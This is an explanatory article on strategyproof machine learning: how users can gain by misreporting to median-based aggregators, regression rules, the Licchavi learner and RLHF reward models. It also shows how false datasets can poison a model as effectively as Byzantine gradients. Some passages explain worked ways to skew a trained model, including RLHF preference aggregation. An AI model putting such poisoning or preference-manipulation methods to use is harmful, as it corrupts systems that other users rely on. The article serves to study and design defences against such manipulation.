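One user can cancel a total pull of at most 1, so they can move the geometric median only to points where the other users' total pull is 1 or less. As long as the other reports don't all lie on one line, the user can get any of these points by reporting it.

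A user whose ideal point is reachable therefore gets it by reporting honestly. If it isn't reachable, the user wants the nearest reachable point, but an honest report may produce a different one. Under the coordinate-wise median, an honest report always produces the nearest point. Under the geometric median, it does if the reachable set is round, but often doesn't if the set is flat.

The proof that the gain has no limit uses a very flat reachable set. Suppose 1,000 other users form four equal groups that report (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1). Without another user, the geometric median is (0, 0). The groups lie almost directly to the left and right of it, so after a small step sideways, the users' pulls barely change direction and still nearly cancel. A small step up turns every pull slightly downwards. One more user can therefore move the result about 1 unit to the left or right,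 but only about 0.01 up or down. The reachable set is close to an ellipse 100 times as wide as it is high.

If a user whose ideal is (5, 9) reports it honestly, the result is about (0.46, 0.01), at a distance of 10.07 from the ideal. If they report (5, 0.1) instead, the result moves to about (1, 0), at a distance of 9.85, which is about 2% closer. The lie helps because the user has almost no influence on the second coordinate and does better to use nearly all of their pull on the first.

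The ratio is much larger for some ideals just outside the ellipse, near its ends, where the best lie can bring the result about five times as close as honesty does. If the groups' first coordinates are X and −X instead of 10 and −10, this ratio is (1 + X²) / (2X) when there are enough users. It is about 50 for X = 100 and grows without limit as X increases, so the geometric median isn't α-strategyproof for any α.

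These large factors apply to tiny distances. In the proof, the honest result misses the user's ideal by 1 / V^1.5, where V is the number of other users, or about 0.00003 when there are 1,000 of them. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that a lie can gain much only if the ideal is in a very precise place, and they consider strong incentives to lie unlikely in practice. With the four groups of 250 users, no lie can bring the result more than about a quarter of a unit closer to the user's ideal, wherever it is. This limit shrinks as the number of users grows.

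### A guarantee for large numbers of users

No bound holds for every possible set of reports, so El-Mhamdi and colleagues looked for one that holds for most of them. They assume that the other users' reports are drawn independently from one distribution with a smooth density, and that each report has at least five coordinates. As the number of users grows, it then becomes almost certain that no user can gain more than a factor of 1 + α by lying, apart from an arbitrarily small margin. They call this property asymptotic α-strategyproofness.

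The value of α depends on H, the Hessian of the average distance to the reports, evaluated at the median. H measures how quickly the users' average pull grows as the result moves away from the median in each direction. For the four groups, the pull grows 100 times as fast when the result moves up as when it moves sideways.

The theorem gives α = SKEW(H), defined as

SKEW(H) = the largest value of |x| |Hx| / (x · Hx) − 1

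over all vectors x other than zero, where |x| is the length of x and x · Hx is the dot product. To see where this comes from, let x be the direction from the honest result to the user's ideal. For a large number of users, Hx is then the direction perpendicular to the edge of the reachable set. If x and Hx point the same way, the honest result is already the nearest reachable point. If they differ by an angle θ, the best lie multiplies the remaining distance by cos θ. SKEW(H) is 1 / cos θ − 1 for the largest angle that H can produce.

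This argument works only if the reachable set is almost an ellipsoid, a higher-dimensional ellipse. Reports very close to the median would distort this shape, because those users' pulls change direction sharply when the result moves past them. Such reports are rare in high dimensions, because the chance that a random report falls within a small distance r of the median is roughly proportional to r^d, where d is the number of coordinates.

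SKEW is easier to calculate from H's eigenvalues, which measure the resistance along the matrix's main axes. Let L be the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that

(1 + L) / (2√L) − 1 ≤ SKEW(H) ≤ L − 1

and that the lower bound is exact in two dimensions.

The lower bound is exact in every dimension, so the guarantee is much better than the upper bound suggests. *Antieigenvalue Analysis, New Applications* (Gustafson, 2015) gives a formula for the largest angle by which a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues can turn a vector. The cosine of this angle is 2√(λ₁λₙ) / (λ₁ + λₙ), where λ₁ and λₙ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues. The lower bound equals 1 divided by this cosine, minus 1, for any number of coordinates.

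| L | Exact value of SKEW | Upper bound, L − 1 | Largest factor gained by lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 3 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 4.05 | 99 | 5.05 |
| 10,000 | 49.0 | 9,999 | 50.0 |

The third row matches the four groups, for which L is 100.

L depends on whether there are users near the median, as well as on how stretched out the reports are. Suppose the reports follow a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution that spreads ten times as widely in the first coordinate as in the second. This is the same proportion as in the four groups, but L is only about 2.7, and SKEW is about 0.13. (The theorem doesn't cover two dimensions, though the formula still describes the shape of the ellipse.) The Gaussian has some users close to the median on every side, and their pulls resist movement in all directions. Two distant camps with nobody in between leave much more room for manipulation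 than a wide range of opinion does.

The guarantee depends only on what the other users report, so they don't have to be honest. But it assumes the reports are independent, so it doesn't cover users who coordinate or react to one another. It also doesn't specify how many users a particular platform needs.

### Testing the effect of skew

El-Mhamdi and colleagues tested the effect in a simulation. They drew 500,000 two-dimensional reports from a Gaussian distribution with variances c and 1/c, so the reports spread c times as widely in the first coordinate as in the second. They added 5,000 strategic users with the same ideal and the same report, which gave them about 1% of the voting power.

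To find an ideal that would reward lying, the researchers measured how far the strategic users could push each coordinate, then combined the two extreme values. They searched a grid of possible reports around this ideal for the one with the largest gain. The gain rose with c, as the theory predicts.

The search shows only that gains of at least this size are possible. A different ideal or a report outside the grid might have produced a larger gain. The search also gets much harder as the number of coordinates grows. With ten values per coordinate, a grid contains 100 reports in two dimensions but ten billion in ten dimensions. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that when a search finds no profitable lie, the experiment can't show whether none exists or the search missed one.

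### Stretching the space first

The results so far assume that users care equally about every coordinate. Suppose instead that a user minds an error in the first coordinate twice as much as an equal error in the second. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe such preferences with a matrix S, which multiplies each error before the user measures its length. Here, S multiplies the first coordinate by 2 and leaves the second unchanged.

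For this user, α is SKEW(S⁻¹HS⁻¹) instead of SKEW(H). The change can increase the gain from lying or remove it:

- If the result meets equal resistance in both directions, the new matrix has L = 4, so lying can gain a factor of 1.25.
- If the second coordinate has four times as much resistance as the first, L is 16 and the factor is about 2.1.
- If the first coordinate has four times as much resistance, L is 1 and lying gains nothing.

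The geometric median therefore works worst for users who care most about a polarised dimension, where the reports are far apart and resistance is low.

A possible remedy is the skewed geometric median. The platform stretches the space with a matrix Σ, takes the geometric median of the stretched reports, and then reverses the stretch. For example, suppose the reports follow a two-dimensional Gaussian that spreads equally in all directions, and users care twice as much about the first coordinate as the second. Doubling the first coordinate makes users' preferences equal in every direction of the stretched space, but it also makes the reports spread twice as widely along it. This stretch still reduces the possible gain from 25% to about 1.5%. Stretching the coordinate by about 2.5 removes the gain.

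In general, lying stops being worthwhile when the Hessian of the skewed median is proportional to S². The theorem as printed has S^½, but its formula requires S², as do the paper's example and a later proof. Finding a Σ that meets this condition is hard because stretching the space moves the median and changes the Hessian there. El-Mhamdi and colleagues leave open whether a suitable Σ always exists, whether it is unique, and how to compute it.

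They suggest choosing Σ to weaken users' pulls along polarised dimensions. But this doesn't help with the four groups if users care equally about both coordinates. Moving the result straight towards or away from a group leaves that group's pull unchanged, however much the platform stretches either axis. So the resistance up and down stays 100 times as strong as the resistance sideways, and the largest factor stays at about 5.

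If two users weigh the coordinates differently, so that their matrices aren't proportional, no choice of Σ for the skewed geometric median removes the gain from lying for both. Finding the best compromise is another open problem. A platform would also have to learn what its users care about, and users could lie about that if asked.

### Could lying make polarisation worse?

El-Mhamdi and colleagues suspect that the geometric median could start a "vicious cycle". A strategic user does best with a report that lies closer to the polarised dimensions than their ideal does. If every user does this, the reports vary less along the other dimensions, which gives users even more reason to ignore those dimensions. Eventually, users might report honestly only on the most divisive question.

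The four groups show how this could begin. Suppose one more user joins the 1,000, whose ideal is (10, 1), the point a quarter of the others report. This user does best by reporting about (10, 0.01), almost erasing their opinion on the second coordinate. If all the others halved their second coordinates, L would rise from 100 to 400. The most a lie could gain would rise from a factor of about 5 to about 10, and one user could then move the result about three times as far sideways.

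The cycle remains a conjecture, because the paper neither proves that users' responses would keep escalating nor simulates users who respond to each other. The incentive to start is also very weak in this example, since the lie brings the result only about 0.006 closer to an ideal that is 9 units away. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that working out the best lie takes information and computing power, and that a user risks exposure, so a small gain may not be worth the effort. However, a user here can gain almost as much by simply reporting 0 for the second coordinate. If users did that, the platform would no longer learn what they think about that coordinate.

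## What changes when users report data instead of a vector?

Users usually rate videos, label posts or answer questions rather than report a vector of parameters, and the learner fits a model to this data. A user who wants to change the model must do so through the examples they supply, and may care about only a few of its predictions. Both differences affect which lies would benefit the user.

### One label per user

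The best-understood case is regression, which fits a formula that predicts a number (the label) from known facts (the features). *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* (Huang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the clothing chain Zara, whose demand forecasts used store managers' shipment requests. The managers often asked for too much when popular items were scarce.

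Suppose a retailer fits a straight line that predicts a store's demand from its size. The retailer has five stores, with sizes from 1 to 5. It knows the sizes, but only the managers know the true demand, which is 2, 4, 6, 8 and 16. Each manager reports one number and wants the line's prediction for their own store to match its true demand.

The standard method, least squares, picks the line with the smallest sum of squared errors. The table compares it with a line that minimises the sum of absolute errors.

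| Store size | True demand | Least squares, all honest | Least squares, largest store reports 20 | Least absolute error, either report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 7.2 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 10.4 | 12 | 8 |
| 5 | 16 | 13.6 | 16 | 10 |

Under least squares, each extra unit in the largest store's report raises the prediction for that store by 0.6. This number is called the store's leverage, and it depends only on the stores' sizes. The manager wants a prediction 2.4 units higher and can get it by reporting 20 instead of 16. The store of size 4 has a leverage of 0.3. Its manager wants a prediction of 8 instead of 10.4 and can get it by reporting a demand of 0. Any manager can correct their own prediction in this way, so least squares isn't α-strategyproof for any α.

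Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia (2010), in *Incentive compatible regression learning*, showed that minimising the sum of absolute errors removes the incentive to lie when each user cares about a single point. The median is the simplest example, since it minimises the total distance to the reported numbers. A store's effect on the fitted line depends only on whether its reported demand is above or below the line. A manager whose store's true demand is above the line therefore gains nothing by reporting an even higher one. Reporting a demand below the line could move the line but would never raise that store's prediction.

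When several lines have the same total error, the learner needs a fixed rule for choosing between them. Dekel and colleagues' result requires choosing the formula that is smallest by some suitable measure.

In *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions*, Chen, Podimata and colleagues (2018) prove that under every strategyproof rule for this problem, each user's prediction is the median of their own report and a lower and an upper limit set by the other users' reports. In the example, both limits for the largest store are 10. For a single shared number, Moulin turned this condition into a formula with phantom votes. In regression, each user has a different prediction and all the predictions must lie on one line, and Chen and colleagues could not find a formula that covers every strategyproof rule.

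Chen and colleagues extended the result on absolute errors. A learner may weight users differently, as long as the weights don't depend on the reported labels, and it may add a convex penalty that favours simpler formulas. When users report a single number, returning the report at any fixed rank is also strategyproof. The equivalent for lines is quantile regression, which counts errors on one side of the line more heavily than errors on the other, but it isn't always strategyproof. Chen and colleagues give an example with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 in which a user gains by lying.

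### Resistant lines

Chen and colleagues also studied a family of rules based on the resistant line, an older statistical method. The designer picks a group of small stores and a group of large stores, using only their sizes. The rule then finds the line that makes the median error in each group zero, where an error is the reported demand minus the prediction. The designer can also replace the median in either group with another rank, such as the lowest or second-lowest error.

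Suppose the small stores have sizes 1, 2 and 3, and the large ones have sizes 4 and 5. If the designer sets the median error of the first group and the lower error of the second to zero, the predictions are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. If the designer instead sets the higher error of the second group to zero, the predictions are 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16. The largest store then gets what it wants, and the store of size 4 gets 4 units too many. As with phantom votes, the designer has to choose between the lower and higher error before seeing any reports.

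Lying doesn't help under either version, for the following reason:

1. Suppose a lie changes the line. The old and new lines cross at most once, so at least one group lies entirely on one side of the crossing.
2. Say the new line is higher than the old one at every store in that group. The error of every honest store in the group then falls.
3. The error at the chosen rank has to be zero again. This is possible only if someone in the group whose true demand was on or below the old line raised their report.
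4. That manager's prediction was already at least as high as their true demand, and it has now risen further.

The same argument applies if the new line is lower. It also covers managers who lie together, since at least one of them ends up worse off.

With more features, the designer needs one group for each coefficient of the formula, and a flat surface must be able to separate any of the groups from the others. Chen and colleagues prove that exactly one formula then gives the chosen errors. Their proof builds on results related to the ham sandwich theorem, which guarantees that one straight cut can halve several objects at once. They don't know whether a designer can always find groups that each contain a reasonable share of the users. If not, the rule may ignore most of the data.

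Proofs in this area are easy to get wrong. In 2004, Perote and Perote-Peña published a wider family of median-based rules for fitting lines, with a long geometric proof that the rules were strategyproof. Chen and colleagues found a mistake in the proof and a counterexample with six users. In the counterexample, a user whose true label is 3 gets a prediction of 1 by reporting 3, but can move the prediction to 1.8, closer to the true label, by reporting 1.8.

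### What honesty costs in accuracy

A strategyproof rule can still be useless. A retailer with two stores could use each manager's report as the prediction for the other store. Neither manager can affect the prediction for their own store, so neither gains by lying, but the forecasts are worthless.

Researchers therefore compare a rule's squared error with the smallest squared error possible. In the example with five stores, the squared errors add up to 14.4 under least squares with honest reports and to 36 under least absolute error, which is 2.5 times as much. If the manager of the largest store reports 20, the least-squares line has a squared error of 24 against the true demands, which is still less than 36. A strategyproof rule can therefore be less accurate than a manipulated one when only one user lies.

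Chen and colleagues proved that no strategyproof rule can guarantee a ratio below 2 for every arrangement of four or more users. Their best guarantee was n, the number of users, which is useless for a large platform. Huang and colleagues improved on this with a rule whose ratio is at most d + 1 for any number of users, where d is the number of coefficients. A straight line has two coefficients, a slope and a starting height, so its ratio is at most 3.

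Their rule multiplies each user's absolute error by the square root of that user's leverage, then minimises the sum. To see why this helps, suppose the retailer's formula has one coefficient, the slope, and predicts demand as slope × size. There are 100 kiosks, each with size 1 and no demand, and one department store with size 99 and a demand of 99.

- Least squares sets the slope to 0.99, with a total squared error of about 99.
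- The ordinary sum of absolute errors is 99 at a slope of 0 and 100 at a slope of 1. The rule therefore chooses 0, with a squared error of 9,801.
- With leverage weights, the department store's error counts 99 times as much as a kiosk's. The rule chooses a slope of 1, with a squared error of 100.

The unweighted rule does 99 times worse than least squares, and the weighted rule does about 1% worse. The weights depend only on the sizes, so the weighted rule remains strategyproof.

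The proof of the general bound splits the rule's errors into two parts. No choice of coefficients can change the first part, and its squared length is at most the smallest possible squared error. The weighted sum of absolute errors limits the length of the second part. The rule minimizes this sum, so it is no larger than it would be for the least-squares formula. Since the leverages add up to d, the squared length of the second part is at most d times the smallest possible squared error. Adding the two parts bounds the rule's squared error by d + 1 times the smallest possible.

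No deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee a lower ratio for every set of features. For example, if the model has one coefficient and two stores of size 1 have demands of 0 and 2, a slope of 1 has a squared error of 2, while the slope either manager wants (0 or 2) has an error of 4. If a rule always averaged the two reported demands, a manager could gain by exaggerating.

Randomizing the rule can remove the incentive to lie, depending on how users weigh errors of different sizes. For a single number, the retailer could toss a coin to decide whether to use the mean or the report of one randomly chosen user. Suppose the five users want filter settings of 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9. If the user who wants 9 reports 14, the mean rises from 5 to 6, so half the time the result is 1 closer to what that user wants. But there is also a one-in-ten chance that the rule picks that user's report of 14, which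 is 5 too high. The expected gain and the expected loss are both 0.5, so the user has no reason to lie.

That calculation assumes that a user minds an error of 4 exactly twice as much as an error of 2. If users care about squared error instead, the user who wants 9 does gain. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so the benefit of moving the mean from 4 away to 3 away outweighs the risk. The part of the expected squared error that depends on that user's report falls from 8 to 7.

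For formulas with more coefficients, Huang and colleagues' rule randomly selects about half as many users as there are coefficients and fits their reports exactly. Among the formulas that do this, it picks the one that best fits all users' reports by least squares. Selected users can't do better than an exact fit, and the others have little influence over the result.

| Coefficients | No chance, or users mind squared error | Chance, and users mind absolute error |
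|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 11 | 1.83 |
| 100 | 101 | 1.98 |

The table shows the best worst-case ratio that a strategyproof rule can guarantee. The last column is 2 − 1/(⌈d/2⌉ + 1), where ⌈d/2⌉ is half of d rounded up. The difference is large for formulas with many coefficients, but a platform seldom knows how its users weigh errors. The deterministic rule doesn't require this knowledge, because it works for any single-peaked preferences.

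Huang and colleagues disclose that ChatGPT derived the d + 1 guarantee for a weighted rule they had proposed, and that it helped with other proofs. The paper is very recent, but the proof of this guarantee is short and uses only standard inequalities.

A little evidence suggests that the choice of rule affects how much people misreport. Huang and colleagues cite a laboratory study by Perote, Perote-Peña and Vorsatz in which participants misreported more under least squares than under a strategyproof resistant line.

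### Several labels per user

The result on absolute errors fails as soon as one user holds several labels. Suppose the learner must choose a single number. One user holds the labels 0, 6 and 6, another holds 0 and 0, and each wants the number to be close to their own labels. The median of all five labels is 0, which gives the first user a total error of 12. If this user reports their 0, the only label they share with the other user, as a 6, the median becomes 6 and their total error on their true labels falls to 6.

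*Strategyproof Learning with Advice* (Balkanski and Zhu, 2024) describes how Dekel and colleagues fixed this. The learner first finds the number that suits each user best, which is the median of that user's labels. It then replaces each user's labels with that user's median and takes the median of the new list. In the example, the list becomes 6, 6, 6, 0 and 0, so the result is 6. The first user no longer needs to lie, because the learner already makes the change that lying would have made.

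The total absolute error is then at most 3 times the smallest possible, and no deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee a lower ratio. The ratio gets close to 3 when just over half the users each have 6 as just over half of their labels, and all other labels are 0. The learner then returns 6, although about three-quarters of the labels are 0.

Balkanski and Zhu ask whether outside information, such as a retailer's own rough forecast, can reduce this loss. They add copies of the forecast to the list before taking the median. The designer picks a number γ (gamma) between 0 and 2, and the ratio is at most 1 + γ if the forecast is right and 1 + 4/γ if it is wrong. With γ = 0.5, the two limits are 1.5 and 9. They prove this tradeoff is essentially the best possible. They call the second guarantee "robust", but it protects against bad forecasts, not Byzantine users.

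The rule covers only formulas with a single coefficient. Classification, where the learner sorts examples into two categories, is harder still. When the learner must choose among three or more ways of labelling the same examples, the worst-case ratio for deterministic strategyproof rules grows with the number of users. Balkanski and Zhu show that if a deterministic rule uses advice to avoid this growth, its error can be arbitrarily large when the advice is wrong.

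### How a dataset can stand in for a model

*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under certain conditions, a user who supplies a whole dataset is about as powerful as one who can send any gradient, as in the Byzantine model. Some researchers have called the Byzantine model unrealistic because a user who supplies data seems to have less control, especially when trusted organisations own the machines that compute the gradients.

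In this setting, learners fit a personalised model for each user and a global model for everyone. Training minimises the sum, over users, of a local loss, which measures how badly the user's personalised model fits their data, and a penalty that grows with the distance between that model and the global one. The penalty lets users with little data benefit from other users' data.

The proof turns a gradient attack into a dataset in three steps:

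1. Suppose a user's false gradients settle down to a fixed value during training and bring the global model to the user's target.
2. There is a false personalised model that would pull on the global model with almost exactly the same gradient.
3. The user answers a large number of questions as someone with the false model would. The learner fits the false model to these answers, and the global model ends up as close to the target as the user likes.

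In the filter example, the user who wants 9 had to report 29 to make the mean 9. If the platform instead asks users which posts to remove and uses a quadratic penalty, the same user can answer thousands of questions as if their ideal were 29. The learner then fits a personalised setting close to 29 for that user, so the global setting is close to 9.

The third step works only if the learner can recover a model from answers. A condition called gradient-PAC* guarantees this. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and the asterisk means that the definition ignores how much computation is needed.) Under this condition, if a user answers many random questions according to one preferred model, the gradient of the user's local loss at any other model almost certainly directs training back towards the preferred one. This correction grows in proportion to the number of answers, while the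 effect of random errors grows more slowly. If that effect grows with the square root of the number of answers, for instance, a hundred times as many answers bring the fitted model ten times closer to the preferred one.

Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that linear regression and logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no answers, meet the condition. Deep neural networks generally don't meet it. Swapping two neurons changes the parameters without changing what the network computes, so a user has no single preferred list of parameters. The theory roughly applies when a developer trains only a network's last layer and keeps the rest fixed, but an attacker then also has to produce inputs that the fixed layers convert into the right internal values.

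The condition matters to strategyproofness because if a learner recovers whatever model a user's answers follow, choosing data amounts to choosing a vector. A designer can then check whether users gain by reporting a false vector, which is much simpler than checking whether they gain by reporting a false dataset. Honest users need the same condition to hold, since otherwise even many honest answers might not get them a model that suits them. A learner that prevented manipulation by refusing to learn from users would therefore fail the honest ones too.

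For Byzantine robustness, the equivalence means that limits on how well a learner can handle false gradients also apply to false data. Farhadkhani and colleagues derive two such limits. No learner can guarantee anything useful if half of its users are Byzantine. If f of the n users are Byzantine and f is less than n / 2, no learner can guarantee a distance from the honest average smaller than f / (n − f) times the largest disagreement between two honest users.

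Requiring users to hand over raw data doesn't remove this error, because the learner still can't tell which users are honest. The same problem arose in the earlier example of 90 reports of −1 and 10 reports of 1.

False data are also harder to spot than false gradients. A server may notice a gradient that no dataset could have produced, but a user who gives false answers can show the server the full dataset and compute everything correctly. On questions of taste, the user can always claim that the answers are sincere.

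The theorem requires convex losses and attacks that converge, and it doesn't bound how many answers an attacker needs. But in a test on handwritten digits, one user with 2,000 false examples took control of a model that ten honest users had trained with 60,000. That test used a quadratic penalty. A penalty proportional to distance, which limits each user's influence, prevented the same user from taking control with false gradients.

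### How Licchavi limits each user's pull

In their paper on Licchavi, Farhadkhani and colleagues look for a penalty that also makes users honest. (The Licchavis were a clan in ancient India with an early form of democracy.) Licchavi has the same structure of local losses and penalties, and it minimises

sum over users of [local loss(θₙ) + w × sum over coordinates of √(δₙ² + (θₙᵢ − ρᵢ)²)]

where ρ is the global model, θₙ is the personalised model of user n, and i numbers the coordinates. The square root is called a pseudo-Huber penalty. It is nearly quadratic when the two models are much closer than δₙ, and nearly proportional to the distance when they are much further apart.

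One user's pull on one coordinate of the global model is w × gap / √(δₙ² + gap²), where the gap is the difference between the user's model and the global model in that coordinate. The pull is always less than w. Here δₙ is a constant divided by √(1 + the user's number of answers), so users with fewer answers pull more weakly. The table shows the pull for w = 1 and a constant of 10, the values used in the paper's experiment.

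| Penalty | Gap of 1 | Gap of 10 | Gap of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licchavi, 3 answers | 0.20 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Licchavi, 99 answers | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Licchavi, 9,999 answers | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Quadratic, any number of answers | 2 | 20 | 2,000 |

If every user answers very many questions, Licchavi's global model becomes the coordinate-wise median of the users' preferred models. The user who wants a filter setting of 9 then gains nothing by exaggerating.

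The same limit protects personalised models, because the global model can't pull on them with a strength of more than w. Suppose a user's 100 answers pull their personalised setting towards their ideal with a strength of 100 times the distance between them. Under Licchavi with w = 1, other users can move this setting by at most 0.01. Under the quadratic penalty in the table, an attacker who moved the global setting to a million would shift this user's setting to almost 20,000.

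Farhadkhani and colleagues define two kinds of strategyproofness, because a user may want to influence either kind of model:

- **Global-targeted:** a user wants the global model to be as close as possible to their own preferred model. An activist who wants a site to change its moderation policy is an example.
- **User-targeted:** a user wants somebody else's personalised model to be as close as possible to their own preferred model. A company might want another person's recommender to favour its products.

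Both definitions use the earlier inequality for α-strategyproofness, but they require it to hold only with high probability and up to a small margin, because honest answers contain random errors.

The definitions of strategyproofness compare lying with honestly answering a large number of random questions, so they don't cover a user who has answered only a few. Someone who has given three honest answers has little influence on the model, and could gain more by inventing thousands of answers consistent with those three. Whether a learner should discourage this is debatable, since the invented answers may well reflect what the user thinks.

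### When Licchavi makes honesty pay

By the first theorem, Licchavi isn't α-strategyproof for any α, in either sense. An example with two coordinates shows how a user can gain.

Suppose the global model would be (0, 0) without one user. If it moves to (x, y), the other users pull it back with a strength of x + 0.75y on the first coordinate and 0.75x + y on the second. This user wants (6, 0) and can pull each coordinate with a strength of up to 1. If the user is honest, the model ends up at (1, 0), 5 away from what the user wants, because the others pull back on the first coordinate there with a strength of exactly 1.

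If the user's answers follow (2.8, −2.4) instead, the result is exactly (2.8, −2.4), which is only 4 away. The user would rather not change the second coordinate, but lowering it weakens the others' resistance on the first. The user gains a factor of 1.25 here, but the gain can be much larger. If the others pull back with x + ky and kx + (k² + 1)y, some users can gain a factor of √(1 + k²), which is about 10 for k = 10 and grows without limit as k increases.

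This connection between coordinates arises when the other users' answers leave their models uncertain. A user who has judged only posts that are both violent and spammy has revealed roughly how strict the two settings should be together, but not how strict each should be. If everyone else's answers fully determined their models, the coordinates would not interact, and a user would gain nothing by lying.

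The second theorem is positive. Licchavi is strategyproof in both senses if the local losses meet the gradient-PAC* condition and separate by coordinate, meaning that each loss is a sum of terms that each involve one parameter. The proof has three steps:

1. Since the learner recovers the model behind a user's answers, it is enough to consider users who report a vector.
2. Since the losses separate, each coordinate is an independent problem with a single number.
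3. For a single number, the results the user can cause form an interval, and an honest report gives the one closest to their ideal, as with the median.

The third step also works for another user's personalised model. However, the second condition is very demanding. A survey with one set of questions about violence and another about spam meets it, but a question about a post that involves both usually doesn't, because the answer depends on both parameters. Nearly all models of practical interest combine their parameters to make predictions.

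To avoid this, Farhadkhani and colleagues suggest that the platform could rotate the coordinates for each user so that the other users' resistance along one axis doesn't depend on movement along another. In the example with (6, 0), the user would pull on the sum and the difference of the two numbers, and an honest report would give the best reachable result. But the right axes for one user depend on everyone else's data and axes. The paper doesn't prove that the approximation works, and it leaves open how to compute the axes.

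The third theorem measures how much a user can gain if the others' resistance is exactly proportional to the distance the global model has moved, as in the example. If a matrix S describes this resistance, Licchavi is α-strategyproof with α = CROOKED(S), defined as

CROOKED(S) = the largest value over x of [the smallest value over y of |x| |Sy| / (x · Sy)] − 1

where every coordinate of y must have the same sign as the matching coordinate of x, or be zero if that one is zero. (Strictly, these are limits that the expression may only approach.) SKEW, the measure for the geometric median, has the same formula with y = x. Being free to choose y can only make the result smaller, so CROOKED is never larger than SKEW. For the matrix in the example, CROOKED is 0.25 and SKEW is about 0.51. If the coordinates don't interact, CROOKED is 0, but SKEW is positive whenever the resistance differs between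 coordinates.

From this, Farhadkhani and colleagues conclude that coordinate-wise rules are "essentially more strategyproof" than the geometric median. The comparison supports this claim but does not settle it for any particular platform, because it uses the same matrix for both rules, and the same users would usually produce a different matrix under each.

With many users, one person can move the global model only slightly, and over such short distances the others' resistance should be almost proportional to the movement. The paper argues informally that the theorem then applies, but leaves the precise derivation for future work. Its abstract therefore overstates the result when it describes a proof that no user can gain much by lying to Licchavi, since the paper proves this only for separable losses, and for exactly proportional resistance with a small CROOKED.

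### The test on tweets

Farhadkhani and colleagues tested Licchavi on a small language model with about 5 million parameters. They trained it on other text, then fine-tuned its last layer on 20 million tweets by 100 users from the time of the 2016 US presidential election. On a separate set of tweets, they measured how often the correct next word was among the model's top three predictions. Licchavi improved the global model about as much as a learner with a quadratic penalty.

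The result suggests that limiting each user's influence need not make a model less accurate. The experiment didn't test manipulation, because no user lied and the researchers measured only accuracy. The theorem that guarantees strategyproofness also doesn't cover the model they tested, because the model's loss doesn't separate by coordinate. The probability of each word depends on the scores of all the others.

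The Licchavi paper is a preprint from February 2022. In 2026, Huang and colleagues still listed non-linear models and deep learning as directions for future research on strategyproof regression.

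## Can preference feedback for language models be made strategyproof?

A developer can limit how much users gain by misreporting which of a language model's answers they prefer, but only under strong assumptions about the users and the model. Without those assumptions, an exactly strategyproof method can lose almost all the benefit of asking many people.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Developers commonly adjust language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developer uses these choices to fit a reward model, which scores each answer. The developer then trains the language model to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. Researchers call the resulting way of answering a policy.

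Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula. If one answer scores g points more than another, the formula predicts that people will choose it with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−g)). This probability is 50% when g is 0, 73% when g is 1 and 88% when g is 2.

Developers often pool everyone's choices without tracking who made them. The formula then treats disagreement between users as random noise around one shared opinion.

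### Pooled comparisons act like a Borda count

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that this pooling resembles the Borda count, a voting rule. With unlimited comparisons and the ability to assign any score to any answer, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda scores. An answer's Borda score is the share of comparisons it wins against randomly chosen alternatives.

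The proof starts from the fact that, at the best fit, each answer's predicted win rate equals its actual win rate. Otherwise, changing the answer's score would improve the fit. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the answers with the most wins get the highest scores. Ernst Zermelo found the underlying equation in a 1929 paper on tournament results. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell restated the result for RLHF in a 2024 paper on differences between people that are missing from the data.

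A Borda count rewards misreporting. Suppose five users rank four answers to a prompt as follows.

| Users | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Two users | A, B, C, D |
| Two users | B, A, C, D |
| One user | D, C, A, B |

If every user honestly compares every pair, A wins 11 of its 15 comparisons and B wins 10, so A gets the highest score. If one of the users who like B best falsely claims to prefer both C and D to A, but still reports every comparison involving B honestly, A's wins drop to 9 and B gets the highest score with 10.

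Training can magnify the effect. Halpern and colleagues point out that even a small gap between two scores can greatly change the model's answers when a developer optimises strongly for the reward.

Real reward models only approximate a Borda count, because they are trained on few comparisons and have to generalise. Halpern and colleagues also note that many developers replace the individual choices on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the model. The result resembles the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many pairwise majority votes they win. The lie about A fails under this rule, because A still beats each of the others by three votes to two. But other lies can succeed, since the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem also applies to the Copeland rule.

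### Overstating a preference

Keeping each user's choices separate doesn't remove the problem. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening and colleagues study methods that fit a reward model for each user and then combine the models. They describe each answer by a list of features and each user by a list of weights, one per feature. A user's reward from an answer is the sum of the answer's features, each multiplied by that user's weight for it.

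In their main example, user 1 has weights (1, 0) and user 2 has weights (0, 1). The first feature could be how detailed an answer is, and the second how cautious. Answer a has features (½, ½), and answer b has features (¾, 0). An existing method called Pessimistic Social Welfare picks the answer with the highest average reward, at least when it has enough data to determine the users' weights.

| | Answer a | Answer b |
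|---|---|---|
| User 1's true reward | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| User 2's true reward | 1/2 | 0 |
| True average | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| User 1's reward with false weights (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |
| Average using the false weights | 1/4 | 3/8 |

The method picks a if both users are honest, but b if user 1 pretends to dislike caution. This raises user 1's true reward from 1/2 to 3/4 and lowers the average from 1/2 to 3/8.

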